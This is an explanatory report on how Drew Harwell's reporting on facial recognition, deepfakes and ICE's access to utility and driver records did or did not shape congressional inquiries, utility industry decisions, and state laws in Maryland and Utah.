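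The Register, a British technology news site, had reported in late May that someone was offering a large amount of Perceptics data on the dark web. Harwell and Fowler's main contribution was therefore connecting that data to the breach CBP had announced. An unnamed official also told them that Perceptics had been trying to use the data to improve software for matching license plates with the faces of a car's occupants, which CBP hadn't approved. The official placed the breach at the Canadian border, but Wagner later testified that CBP had been testing the cameras at the Mexican border.

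Members asked much more about the breach than about the license searches. Thompson, Torres Small, Higgins and Lou Correa, a California Democrat, pressed Wagner on it. He testified that the contractor had taken the photos off a camera in a stand-alone test system and put them on its own network, apparently in violation of its contract. He also said that CBP had cut ties with the company. He admitted that the test system had lacked the controls of CBP's main network and said CBP was now adding them so that nobody could copy data onto a portable drive.

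Correa asked when CBP had to tell Congress about a breach. Wagner thought the threshold was 100,000, but promised to check. If he was right, this breach was just below the threshold by CBP's own estimate. Correa and Thompson wanted faster reports.

The new controls were a real change, but the breach explains them better than the article does. CBP had publicly confirmed the theft, and Torres Small opened her questions by citing CBP's announcement, without mentioning the Post. The article gave Thompson a convenient summary for the record, but the members could have asked the same questions without it.

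### No federal law by 2026

Congress held hearings and made inquiries after the license story, but it never passed a law restricting the searches. In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats were still trying to ban federal agencies from using facial recognition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) reported that federal biometric systems would need explicit authorization from Congress under the bill. Harwell had pointed out the lack of such authorization seven years earlier. The bill would also withhold some federal grants from states without a similar ban. Its sponsors, listed in Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026), are all Democrats. The bipartisan agreement Jordan described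 in 2019 seems not to have lasted or produced a law.

Some states limited the searches, but ICE's use of facial recognition grew. *American Dragnet*, a later report from the Georgetown center, found that ICE had used the technology to search the license photos of about a third of American adults. By 2025 ICE agents had a smartphone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people by their faces. That September, Thompson, by then in the minority, and two other Democrats demanded to know ICE's legal basis for using it on people away from the border, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*.

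The following June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE intended to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police already had such an app, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). Thompson's question about legal authority in 2025 was much the same as the one his committee had put to CBP in 2019, but it concerned a more powerful tool.

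### The deepfake stories and the Pelosi video

In December 2018 Harwell reported on people who used face-swapping software to put women into pornography without their consent. In May 2019 he wrote about a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that somebody had slowed to make her seem drunk. On 12 June the Post published his article on researchers racing to build tools to detect deepfakes.

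The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on the subject the next morning, recorded in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired it, opened with video clips. One, from Bloomberg Businessweek, featured a cloned voice that fooled a journalist's mother. Another, from Quartz, showed software that controlled a person's head movements like a puppet's. A CNN clip put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the comedian Kate McKinnon.

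Schiff also discussed the Pelosi video, which had received millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. He noted that it wasn't a deepfake, because its maker had altered it by hand, without AI. YouTube had deleted it. Facebook had left it up but labeled it false and slowed its spread after independent fact-checkers judged it fake.

According to Schiff, the fact-checkers' ruling was the immediate cause of Facebook's decision. He gave no reason for YouTube's decision. Either company could have learned of the video from reporters' questions, including Harwell's, or from the millions of people watching it.

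Exposing the video as fake may also have done little for people who had already seen it. Schiff asked how many viewers would ever learn that it was doctored. Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI company OpenAI, expected that only "a tiny minority" would, because corrections rarely reach as many people as the original.

Neither Schiff nor anyone else who spoke at the hearing mentioned Harwell or the Post. The discussion overlapped with all three of his subjects, but the speakers had other sources for each. Danielle Citron, a law professor, described the fake sex videos that had driven the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub offline, a story she had heard from Ayyub. David Doermann knew about detection from running the Pentagon's research program on detecting manipulated media. The Pelosi video was so widely known that every member of the committee had probably heard of it. Harwell's article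 on detection appeared only the day before the hearing, too late to have prompted it.

What members of Congress said at this hearing therefore doesn't support the claim that they cited Harwell's deepfake reporting, though a citation would have been most natural there. They may have cited it in a letter, a bill or another hearing, but their interest in deepfakes doesn't show that they did. The evidence that Congress used his facial recognition stories is much stronger, because the committee printed them in full.

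## Limits on immigration agents' access to state and utility records

A utility industry exchange and the legislatures of Utah and Maryland limited immigration agents' searches of records that Harwell had reported on, but Congress set no limits. His story on utility records prompted a senator's inquiry, and his 2019 story on license photos helped lead to the Utah law. But Maryland legislators had introduced their bill before he reported on their state.

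### How utility records reached ICE

The National Consumer Telecom and Utilities Exchange (NCTUE) is a cooperative through which phone, cable, gas, water and power companies pool customer records. Eight telephone companies, including AT&T, planned it in 1993 to warn one another about customers who didn't pay and to trace people who had moved away owing money. They later invited gas, water and electric companies to join because those companies had accurate addresses. The Georgetown center tells this history in *ICE exploits people’s basic needs for heat, electricity and water*, a chapter of *American Dragnet*.

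The credit bureau Equifax ran the database for NCTUE. It charged nothing, but it could resell the names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, which the industry calls header data, without the payment history. Federal law strictly regulates the sale of payment histories but regulates the sale of header data much more loosely. Equifax supplied the data to Thomson Reuters, the Toronto company that owns the Reuters news agency. Thomson Reuters put it in CLEAR, a search service for investigators that ICE had subscribed to since 2010.

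Utility records can reveal the addresses of people who avoid other paperwork, since someone hiding from ICE can live without a credit card or driver's license more easily than without electricity. Thomson Reuters made a similar point when marketing CLEAR to investigators. In June 2020, an ICE agent looking for a visitor who had overstayed a visa learned from utility records that the person had recently left an address, then emailed Georgia's licensing department for help.

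Harwell described the CLEAR database at the end of February 2021, in a story that The Independent reprinted as *ICE officers used private database covering millions to pursue immigration violations*. CLEAR held more than 400 million names, addresses and service records from over 80 utility companies. These covered fewer than 400 million people, since one person can have accounts with several companies. The Georgetown center estimated that ICE could probably see the records of 218 million people, including about three in four American adults. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, later said that Equifax could resell data on 171 million people. His figure is probably the most reliable, because his staff had questioned the companies.

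The Georgetown center found the documents and gave them to Harwell. It usually publishes its findings in its own reports, but it thought these were too important to wait. ICE's access to utility records through a commercial database had been known for years. The center's new finding was the records' probable source, though Harwell wrote that it was still unclear whether Equifax had got them from NCTUE.

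His story also mentioned that two House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jimmy Gomez, had written to Equifax and Thomson Reuters that Friday to demand documents, so the story's publication can't have caused the letters.

### Wyden's inquiry and NCTUE's decision

Wyden began looking into the sales that spring. In October 2021, NCTUE told Equifax to stop selling header data. Wyden made the decision public on 8 December in a letter to Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates credit bureaus.

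*Senator Wyden Letter to Chopra on Credit Header* (2021) is the best account of how the decision came about. Wyden wrote that it was a "direct result" of action by Comcast and AT&T, both NCTUE board members that had been talking to his office for months. He also wrote that major utilities on the board hadn't known Equifax was selling their customers' data, and that their privacy lawyers first heard of it from his staff.

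If that is true, the companies best placed to stop the sales didn't learn of them from a front-page story in the Post, even though Harwell had named AT&T as a contributor of data. But the companies had an obvious reason to say they didn't know. According to the Georgetown center, the exchange's founders, including AT&T, told the Justice Department in 2001 that they expected income from selling outsiders access to the data. Whether or not the companies knew about the sales, they didn't stop them until a senator had spent months asking.

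Wyden's office credited both the Post and the senator. Its press release, *Wyden Urges CFPB to Protect Americans’ Privacy*, says, "Following the Post report, Wyden began investigating this practice," and its subheading says the companies ended the sales "Following Wyden Investigation." In the letter, Wyden wrote that he began investigating after "researchers and the press" exposed ICE's purchases, which also credits Georgetown's researchers. He did not have to mention the Post, so this is good evidence that its story mattered, though a senator also benefits from crediting a newspaper that will cover his letter.

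Harwell's account of the decision was fair. Harwell wrote in December that Wyden had pushed NCTUE after the Post revealed ICE's use of the data, which matches the order of events Wyden's office gave. However, Wyden had complained that people's privacy shouldn't depend on companies "worried about negative headlines caused by a public letter from a U.S. Senator," and The Washington Post's *Utility giants agree to no longer share sensitive records* ends the quotation at "headlines." A reader could easily think Wyden meant headlines like the Post's, when he was describing the bad publicity that he himself could cause.

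Activists also claimed part of the credit. Jacinta Gonzalez, an organizer at the Latino civil rights group Mijente, told The Hill in *Major utilities agree to stop sharing data with ICE* that the decision was a major development in the "No Tech for ICE" campaign, which Mijente had started in 2018. WTTW's *Utility Giants Agree to Stop Selling Data to ICE* (2021) attributed the change to pressure from Wyden and the campaign, without mentioning the Post. The Georgetown center credited Wyden's action, its own findings in the Post, and months of advocacy by Mijente and Just Futures Law, a legal group. NCTUE said only that it had worked with its members to end the practice and that it "routinely" revisits its policies.

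Harwell's story probably contributed a lot by starting Wyden's inquiry, but Wyden would likely have listened if Georgetown had brought him the documents directly. He was already investigating government purchases of personal data, and a week before the story the Treasury's inspector general had written to him and Senator Elizabeth Warren about the tax agency's use of phone location data.

### What the decision left on the market

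NCTUE's instruction applied only to new sales. Wyden wrote that data brokers kept selling the data they had received before October. The addresses would slowly go out of date as people moved, but birth dates and Social Security numbers would not. The three big credit bureaus also sold header data they got from banks.

ICE may have lost very little from NCTUE's October decision. Its contract for CLEAR had ended in February 2021, eight months earlier, and that month ICE awarded $16.8 million to a branch of LexisNexis, possibly for a similar database. LexisNexis advertised utility records on 210 million consumers without saying where it got them. If those records came from NCTUE, the decision also cut off updates to ICE's new supplier. If not, it mostly cut off a source ICE had already stopped paying for.

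Immigration agents still had other ways to get utility records in later years. In February 2023, the National Consumer Law Center's *Coalition Letter to CFPB* objected that brokers were still trading hundreds of millions of names and addresses gathered by utilities. 404 Media's *Con Edison Refuses to Say How ICE Gets Its Customers’ Data* reported that a branch of ICE had obtained customer data from New York City's power company, which wouldn't say whether it required a warrant.

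In 2020, California banned the sale of utility customers' data to immigration authorities through brokers, but the Georgetown center pointed out that the law didn't stop a utility from sharing data for free, for example to check a customer's credit. Equifax could then resell it. The center estimated that ICE may still have been able to see the data of half of all Californians.

### Maryland's bill came before the story

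On 7 December 2021, the day before Wyden's letter, the Maryland General Assembly overrode the governor's veto of a bill on ICE's access to driver data. Harwell and his colleague Erin Cox had reported on that access on 26 February 2020 in an article that News India Times reprinted as *ICE has run facial-recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers*.

In Utah, ICE agents had to ask a state official to search license photos for them. Maryland let agents anywhere in the country log in and directly search the photos of about 7 million drivers. The state had issued more than 275,000 special licenses to people without legal status. ICE told the Post that it didn't "routinely" use face searches for civil immigration enforcement, but officers who arrested a man in Rockville that month reportedly told him they had found him through his license data.

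The legislators' inquiry and bill both came before Harwell and Cox's article in the Post. In 2018, Delegate Dana Stein had introduced a bill to stop data sharing with ICE, and officials told him then that they couldn't distinguish ICE's searches from those of other federal agencies. Stein and three colleagues later wrote to the department that ran the photo database, which replied on 21 November 2019. Senator Clarence Lam introduced *Senate Bill 649* (2020) on 3 February, more than three weeks before the article. Harwell and Cox took their main evidence from the department's reply, and the Post published their article the day before hearings the legislature had already scheduled.

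Stein credited a different newspaper, The Baltimore Sun. He told the Sun that he had based the bill on its coverage in 2014 and 2016 and on residents' concerns, according to its article, which Government Technology ran as *Maryland Considers Limiting ICE Access to Driver Data*. The Sun, like the Post, had an interest in reporting its own influence, but its stories at least came before the bill. Harwell's July 2019 license-photo story might have encouraged the four legislators to write to the department, since the department replied four months after the story ran. But nobody involved seems to have said so, and Lam had spent years pressing officials about the system.

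The Post also seems to have been wrong in saying that the department had reported "nearly 100 sessions" by ICE since 2018. The Sun reported 14 logins in 2018 and 42 in 2019, a total of 56. *Statement of Harrison Rudolph* (Rudolph, 2020), his testimony for the Georgetown center the day after the article, gave the same total. Either figure understates the number of searches, because an agent could run many in one session and the department didn't know how many.

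### Passage, veto and override

The 2020 bill did not become law, and it might not have stopped the face searches if it had. It would have required ICE to get a warrant for motor vehicle records under the state's public records law. The Maryland General Assembly's analysts assumed that other police requests for those records would be unaffected, and ICE agents were logging in directly to a database that another department ran.

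Stein's new bill, the *Maryland Driver Privacy Act*, was much broader. It required any federal agency enforcing immigration law to present a warrant before seeing personal information or running a face search. Operators of police databases had to deny access to immigration agents who didn't have a warrant, and other users had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they weren't enforcing immigration law. Companies that received license data couldn't pass it to immigration agents without a warrant, and state agencies had to report federal requests every year from June 2023.

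The House passed the bill by 86 votes to 47 on 22 March 2021. The Senate amended it and passed it by 32 to 14 on 9 April, and the House approved the final version by 97 to 42 three days later, according to the bill's official legislative history. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican, vetoed it on 26 May. In his veto letter (2021), he argued that the bill would impede important criminal investigations and said he opposed anything that would make Maryland a sanctuary state. Supporters replied that agents with a real criminal case could get a warrant. The House overrode the veto by 93 to 44 and the Senate by 30 to 15.

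Harwell and Cox's article became part of the legislative record in a footnote. *Statement of Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2021) cited it, along with the Sun's article of the same day, as confirmation that ICE was searching drivers' faces. But Bedoya was the founding director of the Georgetown center, whose staff had been quoted in both articles. He also told the legislature that the state had disclosed the searches only after the four legislators asked. The article may have helped win votes by making the practice better known, but it probably contributed little to the Act. The database provision could have been a sign of the article's influence, but legislators already knew about the searches from their own inquiry and from Georgetown.

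### Utah's law

Harwell's reporting had a clearer effect in Utah, where the July 2019 disclosures seem to have started the debate. The state's public safety department had searched license photos for about ten years under its own policies, because officials and legislative leaders had agreed in 2010 that no law was needed. After the disclosures, the governor and legislative leaders told a committee to review the practice. In September, officials told the committee they had run 3,284 searches for federal agencies since 2015 and found matches in 5.6% of them, according to KSL's *Should Utah stop police facial recognition searches of drivers’ photos?*.

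Legislators needed three attempts to pass a law. Senator Daniel Thatcher, a Republican, presented a draft in November 2019 that would have authorized the searches with some limits. Members of both parties objected, some because they had expected a ban, and he adjourned the meeting before a vote. Senator Curt Bramble, also a Republican, introduced Senate Bill 218 at the end of February 2020. It limited searches to serious crimes, threats to life and identifying people who couldn't identify themselves, and prohibited searches over civil immigration violations.

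Senate Bill 218 never got a hearing, but the department tightened its rules. Raymond (2020) reported in *While some changes made, state facial recognition use remains unregulated in Utah* that each facial recognition request now needed a case number, a written justification and a supervisor's approval. Analysts had sometimes sent several matches, but now returned at most one.

Thatcher reintroduced similar limits in 2021 in Senate Bill 34. The Senate passed it 24 to 3, the House passed it 73 to 0, and the governor signed it on 16 March, according to the Utah Legislature's record. Stevens (2021), in *Government's use of facial recognition software regulated under bill headed to governor*, wrote that the bill largely put the department's existing practices into law. Federal agents could still request a search for someone suspected of illegally crossing the border a second time, because that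 is a felony. Maryland's Act requires a warrant for any immigration enforcement, civil or criminal.

The sponsors didn't cite the Post as their reason. In *Utah Lawmakers Consider Regulating Law Enforcement’s Use Of Facial Recognition Software* (2021), Thatcher told KUER that the state had "absolutely no restrictions whatsoever" on the technology. House sponsor Travis Seegmiller called it a powerful tool that could threaten constitutional rights but was also critical for stopping identity theft.

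Local news outlets were more specific about what had prompted the legislature to act, but they disagreed about whom to credit. KSL and KUER named the Georgetown center. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Use of facial recognition software on driver license photos?* (2019) said legislators were outraged by a revelation "first reported by the Washington Post and New York Times." Jess Anderson, the public safety commissioner, said Georgetown's report had prompted a "good hard look" at the department's policies. He had defended the searches, so he had little reason to exaggerate his critics' influence.

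The disclosures therefore very likely prompted the review and the department's new rules, and contributed heavily to the law that followed 20 months later. Harwell shares the credit with the Georgetown center and the Times.

### License data through Nlets

By November 2025, immigration agents were still getting license data from most states through Nlets, a nonprofit network that connects about 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada. Forty Democrats in Congress, led by Wyden and Representative Adriano Espaillat of New York, wrote to 19 Democratic governors that month and urged them to block ICE's access to the data.

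Their figures came from Nlets. Nlets handled more than 290 million requests for motor vehicle data in the year before 1 October 2025, according to FedScoop's *Dem governors unwittingly share DMV data with ICE, lawmakers warn*. ICE made 292,114 of them, and Homeland Security Investigations, its criminal investigations branch, made another 605,116. Together they made roughly 2,500 requests a day. Many of these may have been unrelated to immigration, since the branch also investigates crimes such as child exploitation.

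Forty-one states also shared license photos through Nlets. The members of Congress wrote that ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, could reportedly draw on the network, but they didn't know whether ICE was running facial recognition on the license photos. If it was, agents had another way to do the kind of search Harwell described in 2019, possibly without asking a state official.

Route Fifty's *Nearly 20 Democratic states inadvertently share driver data with ICE, lawmakers say* includes Maryland among the 19 states, even though the state's Act had been in force for almost four years. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because the Act restricts only immigration enforcement and the figures don't give the purpose of each request. But a warrant rule is hard to enforce when requests arrive through an automated network and no state employee reviews them. The number of requests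 had also been hard to find. Bedoya told the legislature in January 2021 that there seemed to be no public statistics on how often ICE searched Maryland drivers' data through Nlets. When his center and Lam each asked, the public safety department referred the center to the state police and Lam to the motor vehicle agency.

The members of Congress thought few state officials understood what their states were sharing. Each state can choose which agencies may query its data. Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Washington had already blocked ICE's access, and Oregon was preparing to. The letters went only to Democratic governors, so they don't show whether Utah's limits have held.
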